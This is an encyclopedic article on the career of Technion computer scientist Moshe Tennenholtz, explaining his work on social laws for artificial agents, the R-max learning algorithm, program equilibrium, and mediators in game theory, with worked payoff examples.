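# Moshe Tennenholtz: his career and his work between artificial intelligence and game theory

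## Education, Stanford and social laws for artificial agents, 1986–1997

Moshe Tennenholtz is an Israeli computer scientist and a professor at the Technion in Haifa. He studies how programs and robots with separate goals can share an environment without disrupting one another's plans. His work helped bring game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on other people's choices, into the design of such systems when few computer scientists used it.

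Tennenholtz earned a B.Sc. in mathematics from Tel Aviv University in 1986, then an M.Sc. in 1987 and a Ph.D. in applied mathematics and computer science in 1991, both from the Weizmann Institute of Science in Rehovot. The Mathematics Genealogy Project lists the computer scientist Yoram Moses as his adviser and *Efficient Representation And Reasoning In Multi-Agent Systems* as his dissertation. A multi-agent system is a group of decision-making programs or robots acting in a shared environment. His earliest paper listed in dblp, a computer science bibliography, is a 1988 cryptography paper with Uriel Feige and Adi Shamir. His first paper with Moses followed a year later.

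Tennenholtz was a postdoctoral research affiliate and a research associate at Stanford University from 1991 to 1993, then joined the Technion that year, according to Technion's *Tennenholtz Moshe* page. At Stanford he worked in the Robotics Laboratory with Yoav Shoham, and the two published their first joint papers in 1992. They later shared the Allen Newell Award. In a 2013 Microsoft interview about the award, Tennenholtz described his younger self as a student with an "incredibly ambitious vision of 'artificial social systems'". He recalled that he and Shoham were working between computer science and economics "much before most computer scientists and game theorists/economists started to notice the bridge".

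### Games and equilibria

In game theory, a game is a situation in which each player picks a strategy and each player's payoff depends on everyone's picks. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one per player, in which no player can gain by changing only their own. The prisoner's dilemma is the standard example of how an equilibrium can be bad for the players. Two players each choose to cooperate or defect, and they cannot make a binding agreement. The table gives the payoff to the player choosing the row.

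| | The other cooperates | The other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 3 | 0 |
| **Defect** | 4 | 1 |

Defecting earns a player 4 instead of 3 if the other cooperates, and 1 instead of 0 if the other defects. Each player therefore does better by defecting whatever the other does, so mutual defection is the only Nash equilibrium. It gives each player 1, although mutual cooperation would have given each 3. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* entry, the game goes back to early 1950, when two researchers had a pair of colleagues play it a hundred times in a row to see whether they would learn to reach the equilibrium.

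A cautious player might instead consider the payoff each action guarantees, whatever the other player does. Cooperating guarantees 0 and defecting guarantees 1, so the best guarantee, called the player's maximin value, is 1. The maximin value plays a larger part in Tennenholtz's early work than the Nash equilibrium does.

### Artificial social systems

Tennenholtz came to game theory through robot planning. In *On Cooperation in a Multi-Entity Model*, Tennenholtz and Moses (1989) described each agent as a set of finite-state machines (devices that are always in one of finitely many states) and asked whether a group of agents can achieve all of their goals. In one example, Alice, Bob and Chris are on the shore of a lake with a boat that takes at least two people to row. Alice and Bob want to get to a place X, and Chris wants to get to Y, far from X. All three can reach their goals if everybody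 rows to Y, Chris gets off, and the others go on to X. But Alice and Bob could leave Chris behind and avoid the extra rowing. Tennenholtz and Moses therefore defined several kinds of "stable" plan. Their rational stability criterion rules out the detour to Y because it requires that no subgroup have a strategy that makes one of its members better off and none of them worse off, whatever the outsiders do.

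The paper also covered robots that break down and agents that lie about their goals. Deciding whether a joint plan exists in its planning problem is PSPACE-complete, which means that every known method can take time exponential in the size of the description.

The next step was to change the environment so that agents would need less joint planning. Moses and Tennenholtz set out this programme in a 1990 Weizmann technical report, whose journal version is *Artificial Social Systems* (1995). Their opening example is a warehouse where fifty robots fetch and store goods for different customers. A central controller could dictate every move, but the communication and processing it needs grow quickly with the number of robots, and everything stops if it fails. Letting the robots act freely and resolving conflicts as they occur is no better when a conflict is expensive. Moses and Tennenholtz proposed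 a compromise in which each agent plans for itself, within restrictions set in advance for all of them.

Such a restriction is called a social law. In their model, each agent has a set of states and, in each state *s*, a set of actions *A(s)* that it can physically perform. A social law replaces *A(s)* with a smaller set. A plan assigns an action to every state, and it guarantees a goal only if the agent reaches that goal regardless of what the others do. Without a social law, there may be no such plan. For example, if other cars can enter a junction at any moment, no plan guarantees that a car will get across, but a right-of-way rule can make such a plan possible.

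A law limits each agent's options but gives it better guarantees, because the other agents are bound too. The law must be strict enough to prevent collisions while still letting agents reach their goals, which a ban on all movement would not do. Moses and Tennenholtz called the search for a workable compromise the "golden mean" problem. In a game with *n* players and a common set of strategies *S*, the problem is to find a permitted subset of *S* such that, for every acceptable goal, some permitted strategy earns at least a threshold payoff ε against every combination of permitted strategies that the other *n* − 1 players might choose.

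### Why finding a useful law is hard

The best-known formulation of the programme is in Shoham and Tennenholtz (1995), *On social laws for artificial agent societies*. They call the states an agent might start from or want to reach "focal". A law is useful if, for any two focal states, an agent has a legal plan guaranteed to take it from one to the other, as long as the other agents obey the law.

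Finding a useful law, or establishing that none exists, is NP-complete. One can quickly check a proposed law using the plans that come with it, but finding one is at least as hard as solving 3-SAT, a well-known logic problem. In 3-SAT, one has a list of clauses such as "x or y or not-z" and must choose true or false for each variable so that every clause holds. To turn this into a problem about laws, Shoham and Tennenholtz constructed an agent that must pass through a row of states, one per clause. Each term of the clause gives the agent an action, and the action for "x" moves it forward only if the law forbids the action for "not-x". A law that gets the agent to the end of the row therefore sets enough variables to satisfy every clause. A fast general method for finding useful laws would thus also solve 3-SAT quickly, and nobody has a fast method for 3-SAT.

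Moses and Tennenholtz, who had proved a similar result for their own model, considered this difficulty less serious than it looks. The designer solves the problem once, before the system starts, and can use trial and error because candidate solutions are quick to check. Agents that met the same difficulty in the middle of a conflict would not have time for this.

Shoham and Tennenholtz also found tractable cases. In one, the agent's state splits into a modest number of components, such as position, orientation and arm angle, and only a few laws affect each component. In another, each state has few transitions, the number of focal states is fixed, and the plans between focal states are short and pass through a predictable sequence of states. The problem becomes NP-complete again if any of the conditions on focal states and plans is dropped.

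### A traffic law for robots

The same paper works through one example by hand, in which *m* robots move on a grid of *n* × *n* points representing the aisles of a warehouse. At each step a robot stays where it is or moves to a neighbouring point, and two robots collide if they are on the same point. A move takes one unit of time and one of energy, but the first move after a stop takes *c* units of each, where *c* is greater than 1. Destinations arrive at random times.

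Suppose first that the robots are blind. A law can still prevent every collision by requiring all robots to move constantly, at the same speed, along a single closed path that snakes through the whole grid, so that none catches up with another. This law leaves the programmer of an individual robot nothing to decide, and it can force very long detours. On a 100 × 100 grid the loop has 10,000 points, and a robot whose destination lies just behind it has to travel 9,999 steps.

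A much better law exists if robots can see others one point away and their number, *m*, is at most on the order of √*n*. It lays a coarse grid of one-way roads over the fine grid, enclosing blocks 2*m* points on a side.

1. Robots drive right on odd roads and left on even ones, and down on odd columns and up on even ones.
2. At a junction, whoever arrived first goes first. In a tie, the robot on the column has priority.
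3. A robot may turn between rows and columns only a small fixed number of times, *k*, before it enters the block containing its destination.
4. Inside a block, every robot drives along the lowest inner row to the far corner and waits there, or behind a robot in its way, for 2*n* + *ckm* time units. It then crosses to the opposite corner in exactly 4*m* − 2 steps and leaves by a fixed route.

The last rule looks odd, as Shoham and Tennenholtz admitted. It works because each robot can choose a path across the block through whichever point it needs, but every path takes the same number of steps. A robot that set off earlier is therefore always nearer the exit corner than one that set off later, so the two can never occupy the same point.

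This law prevents collisions, and a robot that could reach its destination in time *t* alone now takes at most *t* + 2*n*, plus a term that becomes negligible beside *n* on large grids. A trip of length *n* therefore takes about three times as long as on an empty floor. Energy use hardly rises for distant goals, since a waiting robot can switch off its engine. If the restart penalty is low, say *c* = 1.5, the designer can drop the long wait, and trips take only about *c* times as long as they would alone. Shoham and Tennenholtz concluded that robots that accelerate easily may be more useful than a clever communication scheme. The setting is idealized, as they acknowledged, because all the robots move in step and none breaks down.

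### Conventions without a designer

A designer cannot always write a social law in advance. In *On the emergence of social conventions*, Shoham and Tennenholtz (1997) gave the example of factory robots that must join parts with one of two widgets, both invented after the robots were built. Either widget works as long as all the robots use the same one. The designer could not have included a rule such as "use widget A" in the original program, and could only have supplied a general rule for learning from experience that did not refer to particular actions or robots.

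They studied a rule called "highest cumulative reward". Agents meet in random pairs, play a game and collect their payoffs. Each agent remembers what it earned from each action over some recent stretch of time, and switches when the total from the other action exceeds the total from its current one. An agent can follow the rule without knowing the game or what other agents are doing.

Shoham and Tennenholtz proved that, for a class of two-action games, a population following this rule will, with probability as close to 1 as one likes, settle on a single action within a bounded number of rounds and stay there. The class includes a version of the prisoner's dilemma, in which the population ends up cooperating even though cooperation is not a Nash equilibrium. This result depends on the signs of the payoffs. Mutual defection pays −2 in their version, so defectors accumulate losses and eventually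 switch actions. The theorem does not apply with the payoffs 4, 3, 1 and 0, because two defectors who earn 1 at every meeting never have a reason to switch.

They also proved that no rule based only on an agent's own history can guarantee a convention among *n* agents in fewer than roughly *n* log *n* meetings, because random pairing takes about that long to reach every agent at least once.

To find out how fast the rule works in practice, they simulated 100 agents playing a coordination game from random starting actions. The game pays each player 1 if the two choose the same action and −1 if they differ. A typical experiment had 4,000 trials of 800 meetings each, about 16 meetings per agent, and counted a trial as a success if more than 85 agents ended up with the same action. Agents that remembered everything succeeded in 3,010 trials, while those that wiped their memory each time they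 changed action succeeded in 3,298. Old experience misleads because the population has changed since. The best results came from remembering the last 2*n* to 3*n* meetings in the whole population. With a window of 3*n*, all agents agreed within 3*n* log *n* meetings, close to the theoretical limit. Updating less often slowed agreement. Successes halved only after the number of possible conventions had grown more than fourfold.

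In this game the rule amounts to copying the majority of the agents one has met, which partly explains why it does so well. In the prisoner's dilemma, however, cooperation emerges so slowly that Shoham and Tennenholtz judged the rule useless there for most practical purposes.

### The assumption of obedience

Even a well-designed social law depends on agents obeying it. Shoham and Tennenholtz acknowledged at the end of their 1995 paper that they had assumed law-abiding agents, and asked how vulnerable such a society would be to rogues. The assumption is reasonable when one company owns all the robots, but it needs justification when each robot has a different owner.

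The prisoner's dilemma illustrates the difficulty. A law against defection raises each player's guaranteed payoff from 1 to 3, so both have good reason to accept it. But a player who breaks the law while the other obeys it gets 4. In the convention paper, Shoham and Tennenholtz avoided this problem by assuming a central authority that guarantees compliance once everyone has accepted the law.

In *On stable social laws and qualitative equilibria* (1998), Tennenholtz tried to find social laws that need no authority to enforce them. He called a law stable if no agent can raise its guaranteed payoff by breaking it while the other agent obeys. A ban on defection in the prisoner's dilemma is not stable, because an agent that defects while the other cooperates gets 4 instead of 3. Some games have a stable law that permits several actions but no stable convention prescribing exactly one for each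 player, so leaving agents some freedom can make a law easier to keep. Other games have no stable law, and finding one is intractable in general. Tennenholtz returned to the prisoner's dilemma a few years later with program equilibrium, in which the players submit programs that can read one another's text.

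## Learning algorithms and program equilibrium, 1999–2004

Tennenholtz was back at Stanford from 1999 to 2002, this time in the computer science department, while keeping his position at the Technion. His social-law papers had mostly dealt with agents that knew what their actions would do and followed the rules. He and Ronen Brafman of Ben-Gurion University now studied how an agent should act when it does not know what game it is playing. During the same stay, he worked alone on program equilibrium. In both lines of work, a strategy is an algorithm, and choosing the algorithm is a move in a game.

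### R-max

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns from rewards which actions to take. It can exploit the best action it has found so far or explore others that may be better. In 1998 Michael Kearns and Satinder Singh published E3, the first algorithm proven to get close to the best possible average reward in a polynomial number of steps, meaning one that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. E3 decides explicitly when to explore and when to exploit. In *R-max*, Brafman and Tennenholtz (2002) doubted that this would work against an opponent, who might be able to stop the agent from exploring.

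Their setting is a stochastic game with *N* states. In each state, the agent and an adversary each choose one of *k* actions. The pair of actions determines the payoffs and the probability of moving to each possible next state. The two payoffs always add up to the same total, so one player's gain is the other's loss. If the adversary has only one action in each state, the game reduces to the standard model of an agent learning alone.

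R-max works as follows.

1. The agent starts with a model in which every pair of actions in every state pays the highest possible reward, *Rmax*, and leads to an imaginary state that pays *Rmax* forever.
2. It computes the policy that guarantees the most in this model over the next *T* steps, and follows it until the *T* steps are over or some pair of actions becomes "known".
3. The first time a pair of actions occurs in a state, the agent replaces the assumed reward with the observed one. Each time, it also records which state comes next.
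4. After a fixed number of occurrences, *K*, it replaces the assumed transition with the observed frequencies and marks the pair as known. Then it computes a new policy.

Suppose an agent faces a problem with one state and no adversary, in which the highest possible reward is 10. It has learned that action A gives 6 and has never tried action B. Its model assigns B a reward of 10, so it chooses B and gets 2. It records the 2 in the model and chooses A from then on. That trial lowers its total reward by 4, so its average over 100 steps is 5.96 instead of 6. If B had given 9, the same rule would have found the better action immediately, whereas an agent that initially estimated B's reward at less than 6 would have stayed with A forever. One trial is enough here because each reward is fixed and there is only one state. With several states, the agent needs many trials to estimate where each action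 leads.

The guarantee rests on what Brafman and Tennenholtz called the "implicit explore or exploit" lemma. The agent's model is optimistic, so the best policy's value in the model is at least as high as the optimal value in the real environment. The model and the real environment give different results only if the agent runs into something unknown, and the average reward can then differ by at most *Rmax*. If the chance of this during the next *T* steps is below *α*/*Rmax*, the agent's real average reward is within *α* of the optimum. Otherwise, the agent has at least an *α*/*Rmax* chance of learning something. The adversary cannot prevent both outcomes, because it can stop the agent from learning only by keeping it among known actions, for which the model is accurate.

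There are only *Nk*² pairs of actions to learn about, so the agent cannot explore at a loss for long. With probability at least 1 − *δ*, R-max achieves an expected average reward within 2*ε* of the best that can be guaranteed by any policy whose average reward settles to within *ε* of its long-run value in *T* steps. It does this in a number of steps polynomial in *N*, *k*, *T*, 1/*ε* and 1/*δ*. As in the social-law papers, the guaranteed value is the maximin value, but here it is averaged over time. The agent must be able to recognize the current state, see the adversary's action and both payoffs, and know *Rmax* in advance. It does not need to know *T*, since it can run the algorithm with *T* = 1, then 2, and so on.

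A polynomial bound can still be very large. The formula for *K* contains the term (4*NT* *Rmax*/*ε*)³, which comes to 64 billion trials of each pair of actions with ten states, *T* = 10 and an allowed error of a tenth of *Rmax*. The theorem is more useful as an explanation of why optimism works. Programmers already used optimistic starting values, which a standard textbook had described as a "simple trick", and Brafman and Tennenholtz formally justified it. They had presented a first version, *R-MAX* (2001), at a conference in Seattle. Ben-Gurion University's research portal lists 802 Scopus citations for the journal version of *R-MAX*.

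### Efficient learning equilibrium

R-max protects an agent against the worst an opponent can do, but opponents usually have goals and learning algorithms of their own. Game theorists had mostly asked whether players who all follow some simple learning rule reach a Nash equilibrium, not whether following the rule is in each player's interest. In *Efficient learning equilibrium*, Brafman and Tennenholtz (2004) accepted this approach as a way to describe people, but argued that artificial agents come from different designers, each of whom can choose any algorithm.

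They therefore required the learning algorithms themselves to be in equilibrium. The players start without knowing the payoffs, and have no probabilities for what the payoffs might be. A pair of algorithms is an efficient learning equilibrium if, for every game in a given class:

- two players who keep to their algorithms each earn, within a polynomial number of rounds, at least about as much as in a Nash equilibrium of the game;
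- a player who switches to another algorithm while the other does not gains at most a negligible amount, and this too holds after a polynomial number of rounds.

Such a pair exists for all repeated two-player games in which both players see each other's actions and payoffs. The players first go through all *k*² pairs of actions in a fixed order to learn the game. They then compute a Nash equilibrium and play it from then on. If one player deviates, the other switches to minimizing the deviator's payoff. The punisher may not know the payoffs yet, so it uses an idea from R-max. It assumes that any untried pair of actions would give the deviator the lowest possible payoff, and corrects this assumption as it observes the results.

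In the prisoner's dilemma, players using this algorithm take four rounds to learn the game and then defect forever, because mutual defection is the only Nash equilibrium. Brafman and Tennenholtz also defined a version that is designed to maximize the total payoff and allows the players to pay each other. This version leads to mutual cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma.

An efficient learning equilibrium may not exist if players cannot see each other's payoffs. Brafman and Tennenholtz constructed two games that look identical to player 1. The only equilibrium of the first game gives 6 to player 1 and 9 to player 2, and the only equilibrium of the second gives them 1 and 500. If the players are in the first game, player 2 can behave as if they were in the second. Player 2 then gets 10 instead of 9, while player 1 gets 1 instead of 6 and cannot detect the deception. Therefore, no pair of algorithms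 can be an efficient learning equilibrium for both games.

### Programs that read each other

Punishment of this kind requires a later round. In a prisoner's dilemma played only once, a player who defects against a cooperator collects 4 and can't be punished afterward. In *Program Equilibrium* (2004), Tennenholtz found a way for players to respond to a defection within the same round.

He started from a point that John von Neumann had made in 1945, in a design for an early computer. A program is a set of instructions, but it is also a file, which other programs can read and compare with other files. Suppose, then, that each player submits a program to play on their behalf, and each program can read the text of the other before it acts. Tennenholtz's example was a prisoner's dilemma between two programmers who decide whether to open some of their disk space to public use. He considered this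 program:

> If the other player's program is identical to this program, cooperate. Otherwise, defect.

A program equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium of the game in which the players choose programs. Two copies of this program form a program equilibrium in the prisoner's dilemma above, where the payoffs are 4, 3, 1 and 0. The two texts match, so both programs cooperate and each player gets 3. If one player submits any other program, the texts no longer match, so the opponent's program defects. The deviator then gets 1 by defecting, 0 by cooperating, or something in between by randomizing. All of these are less than 3, so neither player gains by changing programs.

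A social law against defection failed in this game because a player could break it while the other obeyed. Here, whether the other program obeys depends on the deviator's text, so the deviator cannot get the payoff of 4. This works only if the program a player shows is the one that runs. Mutual defection also remains an equilibrium, because if one program always defects, the other player can do no better than always defect too.

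### The general theorem

The same idea works in games with any number of players. A player's threat point is the lowest payoff the others can hold that player to when the player responds as well as possible. In the prisoner's dilemma it is 1. A combination of payoffs, one for each player, is feasible if the players can produce it by each choosing a strategy, possibly at random. Tennenholtz proved that the program equilibrium payoffs of a game are exactly the feasible combinations that give every player at least their threat point.

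In the proof, the players agree on strategies that produce the desired payoffs. They all submit the same program text, which contains these strategies and, for each player *i*, a plan by which the others hold *i* to the threat point. Each program compares the other programs' text with its own. If all match, it plays its part of the agreement. If only player *i*'s differs, it plays its part in punishing *i*. A player who deviates therefore gets at most the threat point, which is no more than the agreement gives. Conversely, in a two-player game, no equilibrium can give a player less than the threat point, because the player could submit a program that plays the maximin strategy.

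The theorem covers lopsided agreements as well as fair ones. If one program always cooperates and the other cooperates half the time, the players get 1.5 and 3.5 on average. Both amounts are above 1, so this is a program equilibrium too. The theorem does not determine which equilibrium the players will choose, and they must settle on one before they write their programs.

Tennenholtz let the programs randomize, but only independently of each other. He did not use correlated mixtures, in which a shared coin flip coordinates the players, and he left mixtures of programs for further study. Correlation matters in a game where two players get 2 and 1 if both choose A, 1 and 2 if both choose B, and nothing if they differ. A shared coin flip would give each player 1.5 on average. Players who randomize independently sometimes fail to match, so they cannot both average 1.5.

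In *Program Equilibria and Discounted Computation Time* (2008), Fortnow credited Adam Kalai and colleagues with extending the theorem to correlated play, and gave a version of his own. In his version, each player puts a random string into their program, and the two strings together determine both players' actions. Neither player can bias the result, since the other's string is random. Fortnow also dropped Tennenholtz's restriction to programs without loops, which had ensured that every program finishes. Instead, he reduced a player's payoff slightly for each step of computation and gave a payoff of zero to a player whose program never stops.

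### Precedents and fragility

The copy-checking program predates Tennenholtz's work. Preston McAfee described it in 1984 and J. V. Howard in 1988, as Oesterheld (2022) recounts in *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria*. Howard also wrote a BASIC program that printed "Same Program" when given its own text. Ariel Rubinstein presented the idea again in a 1998 book, with a general theorem of the same kind as Tennenholtz's. Tennenholtz, who mentioned Howard's work, named the equilibrium and defined a formal language for the permitted programs. His claim to originality is therefore stronger for this framework, which later researchers used, than for the copy-checking program itself.

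The main objection to the copy-checking program is that any difference in the text prevents cooperation. *Program equilibrium* (van der Hoek, Witteveen and Wooldridge, 2011) reports that Howard had already noticed that adding a few spaces was enough. In episode 49 of the podcast AXRP (2026), the computer scientist Caspar Oesterheld gave another example. One player writes "if the programs are equal, cooperate, otherwise defect", and the other writes "if the programs are different, defect, otherwise cooperate". The two programs mean the same thing, yet they defect against each other. Programmers who work separately are unlikely to write identical programs unless they can agree on the exact text beforehand.

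Comparing what the programs do instead of how they are written would avoid this problem, but no general method can decide whether two arbitrary programs behave the same. Van der Hoek and his co-authors therefore used a simpler strategy language in which programs can check properties of one another's behaviour. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2014) instead describes a program that cooperates if it can find a mathematical proof that its opponent will cooperate with it. Two such programs cooperate, by a result in logic called Löb's theorem, although each seems to need the other to cooperate first. In practice, however, it may be impossible to prove anything useful about an opponent such as a large neural network.

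### Simulating the opponent

Oesterheld's *Robust program equilibrium* (2018) proposed a program that needs neither identical texts nor proofs. With a small probability *ε*, it cooperates. Otherwise, it runs the opponent's program against its own and copies the opponent's action.

When two such programs meet, one simulates the other, which may simulate the first in turn. Each level has a chance *ε* of ending the chain, without which the simulations would never end. The chain therefore stops with probability 1, after ten program runs on average if *ε* = 0.1. The last program in the chain cooperates, and every program above it copies it.

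The payoffs show why exploiting this program is a bad idea. Suppose an opponent cooperates with probability *q*. Oesterheld's program then cooperates with probability *ε* + (1 − *ε*)*q*, and with the payoffs 4, 3, 1 and 0 the opponent earns on average

1 + 3*ε* + (2 − 3*ε*)*q*.

As long as *ε* is below 2/3, this increases with *q*, so the opponent does best by always cooperating, for a payoff of 3. With *ε* = 0.1, constant defection yields only 1.3. The formula depends on how the opponent behaves, not on how its program is written, so extra spaces in the program don't affect the result. Oesterheld compared the program to tit for tat, the strategy for repeated games that starts by cooperating and then copies the other player's last move.

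Oesterheld later showed that his program also cooperates with several of the proof-based programs, although they work very differently. The copy-checking program cooperates with none of them. The cooperation Oesterheld showed is good evidence that his program is robust in the prisoner's dilemma, but he acknowledged in the AXRP interview that researchers still lack a formal definition of robustness.

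The repair recovers only part of Tennenholtz's theorem. With three players, each program would have to simulate two others, and for small *ε* the simulations multiply faster than they end. In *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024), Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer solved this by giving all programs access to the same random numbers, so that the simulations stop at the same depth. Their programs can sustain any feasible payoffs strictly above the threat points, including correlated ones. They also proved that without shared random numbers, simulation-based programs of the kind they considered cannot sustain all the payoffs covered by Tennenholtz's theorem.

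Recent studies have used language models to write or interpret the programs. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, gave models the code of 239 strategies and asked them to predict whether each would cooperate for ten rounds with a player that always cooperates. The best model was right 88% of the time with the strategies' names hidden, and 84% with every identifier scrambled. When models wrote programs to play against each other in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, the programs soon relied less on the opponent's code and more on the opponent's past moves. In a simulation of which types of agent would spread, both cooperative and deceptive populations were stable. Glass (2026), in *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game*, used strategies written in ordinary English instead of programs, and had a language model decide whether each would share money with the others.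 Strategies that shared only with cooperative partners did best. Small differences in wording mattered much less than in a copy test, though the model could misread a strategy. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, settled an open problem about how two proof-based programs play against each other, and checked their results with the proof assistant Lean. They also studied programs with only partial information about their opponents, and found that cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma increased with the amount of information.

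## Mediators, Microsoft Research and awards, 2003–2019

In the late 1990s, Tennenholtz worked on distributed games with Dov Monderer, a colleague at the Technion. This was part of an effort, which Tennenholtz described in *Electronic Commerce*, to bring features of distributed computer systems into game theory. The two then asked how a trustworthy third party could help players who cannot reach a good outcome by themselves. Program equilibrium had relied on players reading each other's programs, but Monderer and Tennenholtz kept the programs private and gave the third party one of two modest powers, either to promise money or to offer to play on someone's behalf.

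### Steering a game with promises

In *K-Implementation* (2004), Monderer and Tennenholtz considered an outsider who wants to influence a game but does not control its rules. A network manager, for example, usually cannot rewrite the communication protocol. The outsider can only promise the players extra money if certain outcomes occur, and the players believe these promises. It cannot forbid a strategy, force anyone to act or collect fines.

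Suppose two users each choose between a fast and a slow server. The fast server is worth 6 to a user who has it alone and 3 to each user if they share it. The slow server is worth 4 to a user who has it alone and 2 to each if they share it. In the table, user 1's payoff comes first.

| | User 2 picks fast | User 2 picks slow |
|---|---|---|
| **User 1 picks fast** | 3, 3 | 6, 4 |
| **User 1 picks slow** | 4, 6 | 2, 2 |

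The users do best if they choose different servers, which they can do in two ways. Both are Nash equilibria, but each user prefers the one in which they get the fast server. If both choose the fast server, they get 3 each.

The outsider now promises user 1 an extra 10 if both pick fast, and user 2 an extra 10 if both pick slow.

| | User 2 picks fast | User 2 picks slow |
|---|---|---|
| **User 1 picks fast** | 13, 3 | 6, 4 |
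| **User 1 picks slow** | 4, 6 | 2, 12 |

User 1 should now pick fast whatever user 2 does, since 13 is more than 4 and 6 is more than 2. User 2 should pick slow whatever user 1 does, since 4 is more than 3 and 12 is more than 6. So user 1 picks fast and earns 6, and user 2 picks slow and earns 4. Neither promise applies, so the outsider pays nothing.

The argument requires only that neither user plays a dominated strategy, meaning one that is never better than some alternative and sometimes worse. Neither has to predict what the other will do. The *k* in "k-implementation" is the most the outsider might have to pay when players avoid dominated strategies.

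Monderer and Tennenholtz also found the lowest price of any single outcome in a finite game. For each player, take the most that the player could gain by departing from the outcome alone, and add these amounts up. In symbols, if *z* is the desired outcome and *U<sub>i</sub>* is player *i*'s payoff, the price is

*k*(*z*) = Σ<sub>*i*</sub> max<sub>*x<sub>i</sub>*</sub> [*U<sub>i</sub>*(*x<sub>i</sub>*, *z*<sub>−*i*</sub>) − *U<sub>i</sub>*(*z*)],

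where *z*<sub>−*i*</sub> means that everyone except *i* keeps to *z*. In a Nash equilibrium nobody gains by departing alone, so the price is zero. The converse holds too: an outsider can bring about an outcome for free only if it is a Nash equilibrium.

Cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma is not an equilibrium, so the outsider has to pay for it. With the payoffs 4, 3, 1 and 0, each player gains 1 by defecting against a cooperator, so the price is 2. The outsider can promise each player 1 for cooperating with a cooperator and 2 for cooperating with a defector. Cooperating then earns 4 against a cooperator and 2 against a defector, while defecting earns 4 and 1. Defection is now dominated, so both players cooperate and the outsider pays each of them 1.

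Monderer and Tennenholtz proved that the problem becomes NP-hard if the outsider would accept any of several outcomes and wants the cheapest way to ensure one of them. In an auction, the outsider sees what bidders do but not what the goods are worth to them. This private information makes free implementation impossible in general, but the two researchers showed that it remains possible for certain equilibria of a well-known family of auctions.

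The outsider has to be credible, which in the server example means being able to pay 10, though it never expects to. The scheme is also open to collusion, because the promises only deter a user who acts alone. If both users pick fast, they collect 16 between them instead of 10, so user 1 could bribe user 2 to pick fast.

### Mediators

The next paper, Monderer and Tennenholtz (2006), studied groups of players that deviate together. It defined a mediator as a reliable party that asks players for the right to play on their behalf and then acts as it announced beforehand. The mediator cannot force anyone to accept, and a player who declines plays the game directly. Brokers and network routers already do something similar.

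In *Game-Theoretic Recommendations* (2008), Tennenholtz described a mediator for the prisoner's dilemma. If both players delegate to it, it cooperates for both. If only one does, it defects for that player. The table shows the row player's payoffs, using the same values as earlier.

| | The other delegates | The other cooperates | The other defects |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Delegate** | 3 | 4 | 1 |
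| **Cooperate** | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| **Defect** | 1 | 4 | 1 |

Delegating is never worse than defecting, and it is better if the other player delegates too. It is always better than cooperating. Two players who both delegate earn 3 each, and they cannot both do better even by changing their strategies together, because no outcome gives both of them more than 3. This is a strong equilibrium, meaning that no group of players can all gain by changing their strategies together. Mutual defection is still a Nash equilibrium, but not a strong one, because both players would gain if they both delegated.

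Like the copy-checking program, the mediator makes one player's cooperation depend on the other's. It requires a different kind of trust because players let it choose their moves, whereas players who submit programs must trust that the text they read is what will run. A dishonest mediator could cooperate for a player whose opponent has defected, leaving the cooperating player with 0.

In return, the players don't have to publish anything or agree on the exact wording of a program. They only accept or refuse the same offer. A mediator therefore seems more practical when both players already trust the same platform or broker. Otherwise, readable programs seem better.

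Mediators help in much larger games too. Monderer and Tennenholtz proved that in a symmetric game with *n* players, a mediator can make the outcome with the highest total payoff stable against every group of up to *k* players if *k*! divides *n*. Tennenholtz illustrated this with the Israeli parliament, which has 120 members. Since 120 is 5!, a mediator could make the best outcome of any such game among them stable against groups of up to five. If *k*! does not divide *n*, a mediator is not guaranteed to be able to do this.

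With Ola Rozenfeld, Tennenholtz later combined promised payments with a more powerful kind of mediator. They sought outcomes that no group of players would want to leave, whatever the other players do. Hardly any interesting game has such an outcome without help, but the two found a broad class of games in which a mediator can create one.

### What should a player do?

In *Game-Theoretic Recommendations*, an invited paper for a 2008 conference on multi-agent systems in Estoril, Portugal, Tennenholtz addressed how a player without a mediator should choose a strategy. He accepted Nash equilibrium, the standard tool of the field, as a useful description of behaviour, but argued that it does not tell a player how to act. An equilibrium strategy is a best reply only if the other players keep to their parts of the same equilibrium, which Tennenholtz considered "an unreasonably strong assumption".

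In the server game without promises, a user who wants to "play the equilibrium" must guess which of the two equilibria the other user has in mind, and a wrong guess sends both users to the same server.

One alternative is to look for a strategy with a good guarantee. In the server game, a user can pick fast with probability 0.4 and slow with probability 0.6. If the other user picks fast, the first user gets 0.4 × 3 + 0.6 × 4 = 3.6 on average. If the other picks slow, the average is 0.4 × 6 + 0.6 × 2, which is also 3.6. Each user also averages 3.6 in the game's third equilibrium, where both randomize, but the cautious user gets this amount without assuming anything about the other.

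Tennenholtz called the search for such strategies competitive safety analysis. In an extended version of the server problem, he found a strategy that guarantees at least 8/9 of the equilibrium payoff. With two servers of arbitrary speeds, the guarantee falls to 3/4.

The approach does not work everywhere. Tennenholtz and Danny Kuminov applied it to auctions for advertising slots. If all *N* bidders know what the slots are worth to everyone, a cautious bidder may be able to guarantee only about 1/*N* of the equilibrium payoff, which is useless in a large auction. The results are much better in the more realistic case where bidders know only their own valuations. If valuations are spread uniformly over a range and clicks fall off linearly from one slot to the next, a bidder can secure (*N* − 1)/(2*N*) of the equilibrium payoff, or 45% with ten bidders.

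Tennenholtz suggested predicting the other player's move and replying to it when no good guarantee exists. With Alon Altman and Avivit Boden-Bercovici, he used machine learning to find rules that link a person's choice in one game to their choices in others. They tested the rules on data from earlier studies and their own experiments with nearly 100 people. Their method predicted choices better than population averages and two leading models of human reasoning did, on every data set and by every measure they used. It needs a record of how people have played other games, which a player facing a stranger may not have.

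### Microsoft Research

Tennenholtz was a principal researcher at Microsoft Research from 2008 to 2014. According to Technion, he founded the basic research activity at Microsoft's research and development centre in Israel. He kept his professorship at Technion, where he holds the Sondheimer Academic Chair. Microsoft noted in its 2013 interview with him that he had also co-founded several e-commerce companies.

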